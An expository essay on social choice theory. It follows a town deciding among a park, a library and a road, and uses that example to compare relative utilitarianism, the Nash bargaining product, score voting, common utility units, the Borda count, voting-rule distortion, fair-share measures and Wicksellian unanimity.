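By Harsanyi's theorem the group must add up weighted utilities, so the proof only has to show that the weights are equal. Suppose three people face three imaginary options, each of which is a different person's favourite and tied for worst for the other two. These options differ only in the names of people and options, so a rule that ignores names must rank them equally. On zero-one scales, each option scores 1 for the person who favours it and 0 for the others, so its weighted total is that person's weight. Since the options rank equally, these totals are equal, and so are the weights. Adding real options that lie within everyone's scale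 changes nothing, and neither does then removing the three imaginary ones.

The theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. For a town of 9,000 residents, that means at least 18,004 options, and every resident must be able to rank lotteries over all of them. Peitler and Schlag show that with fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules also meet their conditions, so the axioms don't single out the zero-one rule when a large electorate has a short list of options.

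Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. This makes the two people's weights equal, provided we measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent increase in a person's probability of getting their best option instead of their worst. That measure is the zero-one scale, so the condition assumes that the scale is the right one. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgement, and accept that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not.

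### Which options set the scale?

Suppose someone proposes leaving the plot empty, which every group ranks last. On the original scale, the empty plot is worth −0.1 to groups 1 and 3, who would hardly mind it, and −1 to group 2, who would hate it. If the original numbers are on one common scale, the library still has the highest sum.

Under the zero-one rule, the empty plot becomes everyone's 0. For group 1, the distance from worst to best grows from 1 to 1.1, so the library is worth (0.8 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.82. For group 2, the distance grows to 2, so the road is worth (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65.

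| | Park | Library | Road | Empty plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.74 | 0 |

The park now beats the library, although nobody wants the empty plot and nobody has changed their mind about the other options. Group 2 dreads the empty plot, so its scale has stretched, and the difference between its favourite and the park counts for half as much as before. This gives group 3, which likes the library least, a reason to propose the empty plot. Riker's worry that whoever controls the agenda controls the outcome therefore also applies to the zero-one rule.

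Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency*. The paper derives unique weights that avoid this problem with options like the empty plot, because they are based on each person's range over the Pareto frontier alone. The frontier contains the options and lotteries that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. The empty plot is worse for everybody than any other option, so it is excluded, and the library again wins with 1.8.

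This repair works only for options that everybody would reject. Suppose the new proposal is a swimming pool, worth 1.75 to group 2 and 0 to the other groups. Group 2 likes the pool best, so it is on the frontier and becomes the top of group 2's scale. The library is then worth only 1/1.75 = 0.57 to group 2, and the totals are 1.40 for the park, 1.37 for the library, 1.17 for the road and 1 for the pool. Adding the pool makes the park win, even though the pool itself comes last.

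The other possible repair is to set the scale by all the options possible in the setting, as in Peitler and Schlag's second theorem. Their case for this builds on Pearce's example of five children. Four would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth dies under x and is cured under y. If x and y are the only options on the scale, each child has one at 0 and the other at 1, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of the distance from worst to best for those four, and y wins easily.

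With only two options, the zero-one rule is majority rule. If the town votes on two projects at a time and sets its scales using only those two, two of the three groups prefer the park to the library, and the other pairwise votes complete a cycle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every rule of this family can produce cycles if it sets the scale afresh for each decision. A fixed scale avoids this, but it makes the town's decision about the park depend on how residents feel about things nobody is proposing, and someone has to decide which of those things count as possible.

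Peitler and Schlag recommend using the menu as the context for bargaining, where people care about their share of what is achievable, and the wider setting for public policy. They warn that a planner who could choose the context case by case could justify almost any decision.

### Multiplying instead of adding

An alternative to adding is due to the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 as a solution for bargaining. For each option, we work out everyone's gain over what happens if there is no agreement, and we choose the option for which the product of these gains is largest. If the town leaves the plot empty when it can't agree, the products are:

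- park: 1.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.55
- library: 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.18
- road: 0.1 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 0.14

The park wins easily. (If each group has many members, every product is raised to the same power, and the order stays the same.)

The product needs no common unit. If we double group 3's numbers, all three products double, and the park is still ahead by the same ratio. Adding a constant to a group's numbers has no effect either, because we multiply only the gains over the empty plot. The comparison depends on the proportions between each group's gains, which are the same in any unit. Replacing the park with the library multiplies group 1's gain by 0.82, group 2's by 2 and group 3's by 0.2. Together these multiply the product by 0.33, so the change is for the worse.

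The product does need a status quo, and it gives a lot of power to people who are content with it. Anyone who would gain nothing from an option reduces its product to zero, however much everyone else would gain. If someone would lose, the product no longer means anything useful. Suppose group 3 disliked the empty plot as much as group 2 does. The library would then win with 1.8, against 1.54 for the park, although group 3's opinion of the library and the park would be the same as before. Relying on the status quo in this way makes sense between parties who can each walk away from a deal. It is harder to defend in a town where the majority can build without everyone's consent.

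Peitler (2024) raises a different objection in *Rational Bargaining*. In a case like Diamond's, two people both want an item that only one can have. Giving it outright to either makes the product of their gains 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin for it gives each an expected gain of a half, so the product is ¼. Nash's rule therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible results. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, under which a lottery's utility is an average of its prizes' utilities. The same happens in the town, where a lottery with a 40% chance of the park and 30% each of the library and the road has a product of 0.74 × 1.39 × 0.56 = 0.58, which is higher than the product for any of the three alone.

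People may like a public coin toss because they want to be treated equally. Peitler replies that the toss itself is then something they value, and that we should imagine the coin falling in secret to see whether the lottery alone is any better. Peitler also notes that the American Arbitration Association says its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. Whatever one thinks of fairness, it is odd to say that a town wants a lottery more than it wants any of the lottery's possible outcomes. Peitler's own solution is the zero-one sum with the status quo at 0. In the town, this gives the same totals as the last table and the same winner as Nash's product.

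### Ballots with a shared scale

Elections could collect something like zero-one utilities directly. In score voting, also called range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Hillinger (2004), *On the Possibility of Democracy and Rational Collective Choice*, argues that all voting methods already work by adding up scores. Under plurality voting, for example, voters score candidates 1 or 0 but may give only one 1. Hillinger thinks such restrictions, and not Arrow's theorem, cause the familiar paradoxes. He proposes a ballot on which voters mark each candidate 1, 0 or −1. With five candidates, and leaving out ballots that treat all of them alike, this allows 240 different votes, compared with 30 if voters may only approve or not, and 5 under plurality.

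Hillinger considers three grades enough because voters know little about what candidates will do. Customer surveys and school reports use five or six grades, often words such as "excellent" and "poor" that someone then turns into numbers. In Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's majority judgment, voters grade each candidate in words and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, so nobody has to decide how many points "excellent" is worth.

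A shared ballot does not by itself make preferences comparable, because two voters can mean different things by "good". Hillinger favors a single scale because it gives all voters the same power to influence the outcome, which is the argument from equal say again. Unlike the zero-one rule, a single scale doesn't require voters to use its whole range, so someone who hardly cares can give every candidate a middling score and leave the decision to others.

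The same freedom lets voters exaggerate. If everyone in the town scores honestly on a scale from 0 to 1, the library beats the park by 1.8 to 1.4. But group 3 likes the library least, and if its members raise their score for the park from 0.4 to 1, the park wins with 2.0. The fixed scale prevents voters from doubling their numbers, but they can still misreport the score of their middle option.

Taking the median instead of the sum reduces this temptation. Voters whose grade for a candidate is already above the median can't raise the median by grading higher. In the town, however, the honest medians are 0.8 for the library, 0.4 for the park and 0.3 for the road, and the park's median is group 3's grade. If group 3 gives the park 1, the median rises to 1 and the park wins under this rule too.

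If all voters exaggerate as much as they can, they use only the top and bottom scores. Suppose each group in the town gives 1 to its two better options and 0 to its worst. Every option then gets 2. If each group instead gives 1 only to its favourite, every option gets 1. The ballots let voters express how strong their preferences are, but once everyone votes strategically, we learn no more from the ballots than we did from the majority cycle.

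### What a common unit would be

Every rule so far divides people's utilities by something before combining them. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, specify exactly what the divisor must be. Their account is modelled on a simple case involving money. If an extra t pounds always raises everybody's utility by t, then the pound is a common unit of utility, and we can define that unit without knowing anything about people's feelings.

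Caradonna and Raines replace the pound with any change to the state of the world that comes in amounts. Write φₜ(x) for the result of applying the amount t to the state x. Applying 2 and then 3 must be the same as applying 5. The change is a common unit for a group if, for every person i, every state x and every possible amount t,

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t.

Choosing a unit fixes a person's utilities except for an added constant. If a common unit exists, the sum of utilities is provably the only rule that compares only gains and losses in that unit and meets the Pareto condition, the utility version of Arrow's independence condition and a requirement to treat people alike.

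A common unit has to be a change that everybody welcomes, and sometimes no such change exists. As the weights of 36, 26 and 47 showed, no shift of probability among the town's three original options benefits all three groups. So on this definition, no choice of numbers makes the groups' utilities comparable. If leaving the plot empty is also an option, any shift of probability from it to one of the projects can serve as a common unit, because everyone welcomes it.

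Suppose we take the move from the empty plot to the library as the unit. On the original numbers, this move is worth 0.9 to group 1, 2 to group 2 and 0.1 to group 3. To count these gains as equal, we divide each group's numbers by its gain, which multiplies group 3's numbers by ten. The table shows the total gain from each project in this unit and in four others.

| The unit is a move from the empty plot to | Park | Library | Road |
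|---|---|---|---|
| the park | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.59 |
| the library | 6.72 | 3.00 | 11.76 |
| the road | 12.22 | 10.63 | 3.00 |
| a coin toss between park and road | 3.33 | 3.36 | 2.67 |
| a lottery: 48% park, 13% library, 39% road | 3.14 | 3.07 | 2.80 |

Each of the three projects wins in at least one row. All five rows are weighted sums of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the weights open, and the choice of unit sets them. The last row is the zero-one sum, with the earlier table's totals multiplied by 1.61. Caradonna and Raines discuss a simpler case, where the prizes are sums of money and everyone agrees on the best and the worst. In that case, the zero-one unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best.

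The Nash product also has a common unit, but of a different kind. Multiplying people's gains gives the same ranking as adding up the logarithms of those gains. Suppose we reduce the chance of the empty plot so that the chances of all the other options rise by 10%. Each person's expected gain over the empty plot then also rises by 10%, which adds about 0.095 to its logarithm. The product therefore avoids measuring people against each other only because it counts equal proportional gains as equal. Caradonna and Raines prove that for a sufficiently varied group with preferences over lotteries, the only possible units are these two kinds and mixtures of them.

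They don't claim that any of these units measures what people feel. A common unit shows that a planner who compares people in a certain way is consistent. If there are several such units, the planner needs other grounds for choosing among them.

### Who may choose the unit?

The choice of rule can determine whether a policy is judged good or bad. In an example of Peitler and Schlag's, a firm charges students $20 and adults $35, and the government considers banning separate prices, after which everyone would pay $30. If consumers' gains are measured by how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did, the ban helps them, raising their total surplus from $71,250 to $82,500. On scales where 0 means no purchases and 1 means a price equal to the firm's cost, students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. By this measure, the ban does harm if the two groups are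 equal in size, and does good only if students are fewer than about 29% of buyers.

Karni and Weymark leave such choices to a social observer, whose ethical views determine how to measure differences in well-being. That is a reasonable account of an ethical judgement, but a popular will that depends on an observer's views is partly the observer's will. Macías would leave the choice to politics. But to choose the unit themselves, the people need a way to combine their preferences about units, and the people in the town would disagree about units just as they disagree about projects. Group 1 would vote for a unit that makes the park win, group 2 for the coin-toss unit and group 3 for one that favours the road. Majority votes on units would then form the same cycle as majority votes on projects.

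A town can avoid this by choosing early, before anyone knows which plots will come up for decision and who will want what. Constitutions adopt one person, one vote this way, and people who are later outvoted usually accept the rule as fair. They could accept a zero-one rule with a fixed list of possible options for the same reason. But the founders of a neighbouring town, whose residents have exactly the same preferences, might have chosen a different unit. One council could then announce that its people want the park and the other that its people want the library, and no fact about the residents would explain the difference.

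## How far can rankings go if they are used more fully?

Rankings need no unit of utility, so a town that doesn't want to choose one might try to use more of the information in its residents' rankings. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that meet the independence condition, which means they compare the park with the road without considering where people rank the library.

### Are third options irrelevant?

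Arrow's framework excludes utilities because it accepts only rankings, and the independence condition also excludes some of the information in those rankings. Mackie therefore calls it imprecise to describe the condition, as people often do, as a ban on using strength of preference (*Is democracy meaningless?*, 2009, the online version of a chapter from *Democracy Defended*). Arrow intended to exclude this ranking information. He wrote that his conditions together rule out comparing utility between people, whether by measuring it or "by comparison with other alternative social states".

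Arrow first defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote. He said the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the voters' preferences are the same after the death as before, and the condition concerns what happens when preferences change, so the example does not support it.

In the 1963 edition of his book, he argued instead that welfare judgements should rest on observable behaviour. We can watch people choose among available options, but there is "no way to observe preferences among alternatives not feasible for society". That is a fair reason to ignore a project that the town can't build. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that the argument concerns one given set of feasible options, while the condition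 applies to every subset of them. The library is feasible, and the council can observe residents' opinions of it as easily as their opinions of the park and the road. The condition still forbids the council to use opinions of the library when it ranks the park and the road.

Mackie argues that defenders of the condition use "irrelevant" in two senses. Nobody needs to know what Americans thought of Abraham Lincoln to decide whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in 2000. But the condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and relevant in any ordinary sense. Mackie concludes that the condition "is not adequately justified in the abstract".

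A better practical defence of the independence condition is that it rules out spoilers. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality voting although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. If Rubio's supporters moved him to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would win. The condition forbids this change of winner, since no voter has changed their mind about Kasich and Trump. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin accepts the aim of ruling out spoilers but argues that a weaker condition is enough to achieve it.

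### The Borda count

The simplest rule that drops the condition is the Borda count, which Ramon Llull proposed in the thirteenth century and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth. With m options, an option gets m points from each voter who ranks it first, m − 1 from each who ranks it second, and so on down to 1 from each who ranks it last. The rule ranks the options by total points.

In an example of Maskin's, 45 of 100 voters rank three options x, z, y, and the other 55 rank them y, x, z. Under the Borda count, x gets 3 × 45 + 2 × 55 = 245 points and y gets 3 × 55 + 1 × 45 = 210, so x wins although a majority prefers y. If the 45 voters then move z to the bottom, x keeps its 245 points, but y rises to 255 and wins. No voter has changed their mind about x and y, so the Borda count violates the independence condition.

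Maskin thinks a rule ought to behave this way, because the position of z is evidence about how much the 45 voters care. Suppose someone values x, y and z at 0, 4 and 10, but we don't know which option has which value. If the person ranks z between x and y, then x and y are 10 apart. Otherwise they are only 4 or 6 apart, so having z in between suggests a stronger preference. The same holds for any three numbers, provided we have no reason to expect one assignment of values to options more than another.

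Maskin's modified condition allows only this inference. If every person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles and puts the same number of options between them, the collective ranking of x and y must be the same. The condition still excludes plurality voting, because Rubio's supporters can change the collective ranking of Kasich and Trump by demoting Rubio, even though he is not between those two in anyone's ranking before or after.

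Maskin proves that, with a very large population, the Borda count is the only rule that meets the modified condition and several milder ones. The milder conditions require the rule to handle all strict rankings, treat all people alike and all options alike, reward added support, and never let a tiny change in the electorate reverse a clear result. They also require that if separate groups would each arrive at the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking wins when the groups vote together. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) extends the theorem to finite electorates with more than three candidates.

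Giving up Arrow's independence condition doesn't settle which rule expresses the popular will, because the result depends on how the condition is modified and which other conditions accompany it. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that meet Maskin's modified condition and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weakened independence differently and combined it with five other axioms to arrive at Split Cycle, a rule that disregards the narrowest majorities in each majority cycle.

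In the town, each project gets one first place, one second place and one third place from the three groups, so the Borda count produces a three-way tie. That is a consistent ranking, which majority voting could not provide, but it doesn't tell the council which project to build. Adding up the groups' utilities, by contrast, put the library first. If we subtract 1 from each score and divide by m − 1, the Borda count becomes the zero-one rule, except that it assumes everyone's options are equally spaced instead of measuring the spacing. It therefore assigns each group's middle option a value of 0.5, while the actual values were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4.

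The Borda count also compares people. Maskin notes that one person who puts x two places above y cancels two people who put y one place above x. No single axiom includes this equivalence, but together the axioms imply it. So Arrow was right that third options can bring in comparisons between people.

Proposing to leave the plot empty cannot change the town's result, as it could under the zero-one rule. Every group ranks the empty plot last, so each project gains one point from each group. But suppose someone proposes a second version of the park with fewer benches, which every group ranks just below the original.

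| | Park | Library | Road | Park with fewer benches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The park now wins. Groups 1 and 3 seem to care more about the difference between the park and the library, because they rank the inferior park between the two. Maskin's inference fails here because it assumes that we can't tell the options apart in advance, but we know that two of these are almost the same.

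Voters can also lie about their rankings. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins the Borda count by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely puts B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean thinks voting rules should satisfy the independence condition because without it "you have gross manipulability". Maskin answers that rules based on utilities are worse, because voters then have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options.

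### How much can a rule lose by seeing only rankings?

We can suppose that people have comparable utilities and ask how badly a rule can do when it uses only their rankings, instead of asking whether it meets certain conditions. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the best attainable total utility and the total that the rule reaches. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced this measure in 2006. A rule with a distortion of 3 always reaches at least a third of the best possible total.

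The usual assumption is that nobody's utilities are negative and that each person's add up to 1, as in the scale that Sen proposed as an alternative to the zero-one rule. Suppose n people vote on m options by plurality. The winner has at least the average number of first places, n/m. A person's favourite is worth at least 1/m to them, because it is the largest of m numbers that add up to 1. So

total utility of the winner ≥ (n/m) × (1/m) = n/m².

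Nobody values any option at more than 1, so no option can have a total above n. The distortion of plurality voting is therefore at most n ÷ (n/m²) = m².

No rule that picks a single winner from rankings can do much better when there are many options. An example adapted from *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) shows why. Suppose 110 people vote on 11 options. Ten of the options are each the favourite of 11 people, and everyone ranks the eleventh, a compromise, second. The compromise beats each rival by 99 votes to 11, and it also wins the Borda count. But if everyone values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, the compromise has a total value of 0 and the distortion is infinite.

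A rule that avoids this risk has to pick one of the ten favourites. But the winner's 11 supporters may be indifferent, valuing every option at 1/11, while the other 99 people value their favourite and the compromise at ½ each. The winner then has a total value of 1 and the compromise has 50.5. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish them. In general, the distortion of the best such rule grows in proportion to m², as plurality's does.

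This is a problem for the modest populist, who thinks the people want whatever option majorities prefer to each alternative. On this measure, an option can have no value for anyone even if it beats every alternative by nine to one.

The town is the hardest case with three options. Suppose the council builds the library. Group 2, which likes it best, may value all three projects at ⅓. Group 1 may value the park at 1 and the others at 0, and group 3 may value the road and the park at ½ each. Counting each group once, the park's total is 1 + ⅓ + ½ = 1.83, which is 5.5 times the library's ⅓. The rankings are symmetrical, so the park or the road could do just as badly. If the council draws lots instead, the expected total is 1, because each group's utilities add up to 1 and each project has one chance in three. The best project's total can't exceed 1.83, so it is at most 1.83 times the expected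 total from drawing lots.

Lotteries help in general. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated exact figures for scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. A deterministic scoring rule picks the option with the most points, and a randomised one picks each option with a probability proportional to its points.

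| Number of options | m² | Best deterministic scoring rule | Best randomised scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.33 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 25 | 11.42 | 2.47 |

As the number of options m grows, the distortion of the best possible randomised rule grows only in proportion to √m. A lottery over projects limits the town's losses, but it is hardly a statement of what its people want.

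### Distances and mistakes

The guarantees improve greatly if people's preferences have some structure. Suppose voters and options are points in a space, perhaps of political opinions, and each voter's dissatisfaction with an option equals the distance to it. Distortion is then the average distance to the winner divided by the lowest average distance to any option.

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit with two voters who disagree about two options, a and b. If a rule picks a, the voter who prefers a may stand midway between the options, at a distance of 1 from both, while the other voter stands at b, at a distance of 2 from a. The distances to a then add up to 3, and those to b to 1. So no deterministic rule can guarantee that the winner's total distance is less than 3 times the smallest possible total, but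 some rules now achieve a factor of 3 for any number of options. One of them, Plurality Veto, gives each option a point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have any, and the last option with a point wins.

An option that beats every rival by majority also has a distortion of at most 3 in this setting. For each rival, most voters are closer to this option, so it can't be far from everyone compared with the best option. The Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat, has a distortion of 5. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) reports that plurality's distortion is 2m − 1, which grows with the number of options, m.

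These results also show how much distortion falls as a rule uses more of the rankings. For randomised rules, *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) gives the best possible distortion as 4 if the rule has only the winner of each majority contest, and 3 if it also has the size of each majority. With the voters' rankings of every three options, it falls to 7/3. With full rankings, Cai and colleagues reach 2.1248, and no randomised rule can go below 2.1126. Even a lottery between just two well-chosen options always has distortion below 3, according to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026), though the proof guarantees only a tiny improvement.

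Mistakes can make rankings more informative too. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a voter with utilities u(x) and u(y) ranks x above y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

β measures how accurately voters rank options. If β is 5, a voter who values x at 1 and y at 0 ranks them correctly 99.3% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the gap is 0.1. In a large electorate, lopsided majorities therefore suggest large differences in utility. The compromise that nobody valued would not remain everybody's second choice, because voters would rank it at random among the other options they didn't value.

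Under these assumptions, Alipour and Goyal prove that the Borda count and the Copeland rule have a distortion of at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many options there are. For β = 5, that is 5.07. Plurality does much worse when there are many options, because they split the vote. With 150 options, its distortion can exceed 70. With only five, the proven lower bound on plurality's distortion is about 1.5, so the theorem doesn't show that plurality is worse on a short ballot. If voters rank without mistakes, plurality has the best order of distortion, and the Borda count and the Copeland rule have none of these guarantees. So which rule looks best depends on how we assume voters turn utilities into rankings.

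All these results depend on the comparisons that rankings were supposed to replace. Distortion is a ratio of total utilities, which need a common scale. If one resident in a hundred prefers the road to the park and that resident's utility can be any size, the loss from building the park has no upper limit. The ratio also requires a common zero, though ranking the totals does not. If we add 1 to every utility in the town's worst case, the park's total still exceeds the library's by the same amount, but the ratio falls from 5.5 to (1.83 + 3)/(0.33 + 3) = 1.45.

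Voters in a common space have comparable utilities because the model assumes that a given distance is equally bad for everyone. The model with mistakes assumes that everyone is equally accurate. This assumption is close to Edgeworth's proposal about noticeable differences and has the same weakness. Distortion measures how much a town might lose by using only rankings, if its residents' utilities are comparable in the way the model assumes.

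### Comparing shares instead of utilities

When people divide goods, their rankings also include how they rank each other's shares, which the independence condition excludes. Suppose Ann has 2 apples and 8 oranges, and Ben has 6 of each. Ann ranks baskets by the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges, and Ben ranks them by the sum of the two. Ann would rather have Ben's basket, because 6 × 6 = 36 is more than 2 × 8 = 16. Ben prefers his own, because 6 + 6 = 12 is more than 2 + 8 = 10. Economists call a distribution envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, so this one is not envy-free.

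The economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2007 that a social ranking should be able to take account of such facts, and that the independence condition prevents this. Whether Ann envies Ben depends on how she ranks the present distribution against one in which they swap baskets. If the question is whether to take an apple and an orange from Ben and give them to Ann, the swap is a third option, so the independence condition rules out using her ranking of it. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, which he attributes to Hansson and the economist Elisha Pazner. It lets the social ranking of two options also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them. For baskets of goods, these sets form indifference curves, which we can in principle trace by offering people choices.

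Pazner and the economist David Schmeidler proposed in 1978 to compare people's shares using these curves, and Fleurbaey and François Maniquet later developed the approach into a general theory of fair social rankings. We choose a reference basket and find, for each person, the fraction of it that they would consider just as good as their own share. The person with the lowest fraction counts as worst off, and a distribution is better if its lowest fraction is higher.

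If the reference is 10 apples and 10 oranges, a fraction t of it contains 10t of each fruit. Ann is indifferent between this and her own basket when 10t × 10t = 16, so t = 0.40. For Ben, the condition is 10t + 10t = 12, so t = 0.60. Ann's fraction is smaller, so she is worse off. This comparison doesn't depend on how strongly either of them feels, because squaring Ann's utility numbers or multiplying them by a thousand would leave her indifference curves, and therefore her fraction, unchanged.

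With 40 apples and 1 orange instead, Ann's fraction solves 40t × t = 16, which gives t = 0.63. Ben's solves 40t + t = 12, which gives t = 0.29, so Ben is worse off. The table also shows what happens if Ben gives Ann an apple and an orange.

| Reference basket | Ann now | Ben now | Ann after the gift | Ben after the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples, 10 oranges | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
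| 40 apples, 1 orange | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

With the first reference basket, the gift raises the lowest fraction from 0.40 to 0.50, so the rule counts it as an improvement. With the second, the gift reduces the lowest fraction from 0.29 to 0.24, so the rule counts it as making things worse. Ann's and Ben's preferences are the same in both rows, so the reference basket takes the place of a comparison of utilities. The rule compares levels and is a version of maximin.

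One obviously appealing reference is everything there is to share. Ann and Ben have 8 apples and 14 oranges between them, and measured against that basket, Ann is at 0.38 and Ben at 0.55. But if a store turns out to hold another 192 apples that nobody has yet distributed, the fractions become 0.076 for Ann and 0.056 for Ben, and the order reverses although neither has gained or lost any fruit. The zero-one rule is sensitive in much the same way to an empty plot that nobody wants.

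Principles of fairness may still favour one reference over another, and a defensible reference may be enough for dividing an inheritance or setting taxes. It is harder to see how we could use the method to define what a group wants. Ann wants the gift and Ben doesn't, so if they choose the reference, Ann will pick the first basket and Ben the second.

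## Can consensus replace comparison?

Ann and Ben disagree about the gift, but both would accept some other changes. Suppose Ann gives Ben three oranges in return for two apples. Ann then has 4 apples and 5 oranges, and her product rises from 16 to 20. Ben has 4 apples and 9 oranges, and his sum rises from 12 to 13. We can call this an improvement for the pair without a reference basket or a unit of utility, because the total is positive whatever positive numbers we multiply Ann's gain and Ben's gain by. Comparison matters only when one person's gain has to be weighed against another's loss, and a group that acts only by unanimous consent never has to do that.

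### Taxes that everybody accepts

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell based a theory of public finance on this idea in 1896. According to *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023), he wanted parliaments to decide on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. Suppose a bridge costs 90, and three residents would pay at most 60, 40 and 10 for it. If each pays 30, the third resident votes no. If they pay 50, 33 and 7, all three gain. If the bridge cost 120, no division of the cost would win every vote. Wicksell regarded such a failure as the "sole possible" proof that a project isn't worth its cost.

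The amounts residents would pay don't measure utility. The resident who would pay 60 may be rich and hardly care about the bridge, while the one who would pay 10 may need it badly. Wicksell saw that his rule is only as fair as the distribution of wealth it starts from. He wrote that "there can be justice only among equals", and he proposed confiscatory taxes on inheritance. But a parliament that required unanimity and included the heirs would probably not have passed them.

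Wicksell expected government to grow under his rule, because people would stop fighting public projects once they knew they would never pay more than they had accepted. He also worried that minorities would obstruct decisions, and was willing to accept approximate unanimity, such as a three-quarters majority. The encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)* describes this as a compromise between protecting people from unwanted taxes and keeping agreement from becoming too difficult to reach.

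James Buchanan, who translated Wicksell, and the economist Gordon Tullock turned that compromise into a theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* follows one person who must choose a decision rule before knowing what the group will decide with it, and who expects two kinds of cost. External costs come from decisions that others make against the person's interests. They fall as more people have to agree, reaching zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity, because every voter then has "a monopoly of an essential resource", their consent. For example, the third resident could refuse to vote for the bridge unless the others paid 60 and 40 and handed over the 10 left after building it, so that the other two gained nothing.

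The best rule for this person minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. For example, suppose that a share k of the group has to agree, that external costs are 100(1 − k), and that decision costs are 4/(1 − k).

| Share that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 80 | 85 |

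Here the person would choose 80%. If external costs were twice as high, the best share would be about 86%. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm them, such as a zoning board's change to the permitted use of a piece of land. They point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

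*The Rule of Unanimity* stresses that people choosing a voting rule don't have to compare "the utilities of A and B". Each person weighs their own expected gains from being on the winning side against their own expected losses from being on the losing side. Everyone might therefore consent to majority rule, even though it will sometimes harm them. This relies on people not knowing which side they will be on. Members of a religious minority who expect to lose most votes will want a higher threshold than their neighbours. People can also consent to a rule without wanting everything it produces, as when a resident accepts majority voting but hates the road the majority votes for.

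### What a veto protects

Every group in the town ranks the empty plot last, so the residents unanimously want to build something. But they don't unanimously prefer any project to another. Whichever project someone proposes first will beat the empty plot, and once the town has built it, no replacement can win every vote. Whoever makes the first proposal therefore decides what the town builds.

Anyone content with the status quo has even more power. Suppose that group 3 comes to enjoy the empty plot and values it at 0.5 instead of −0.1. It will now block the park, which it values at 0.4, and the library, which it values at 0. That leaves the road, group 3's favourite, as the only project everyone prefers to the empty plot. The group could get the same result by pretending to like the empty plot.

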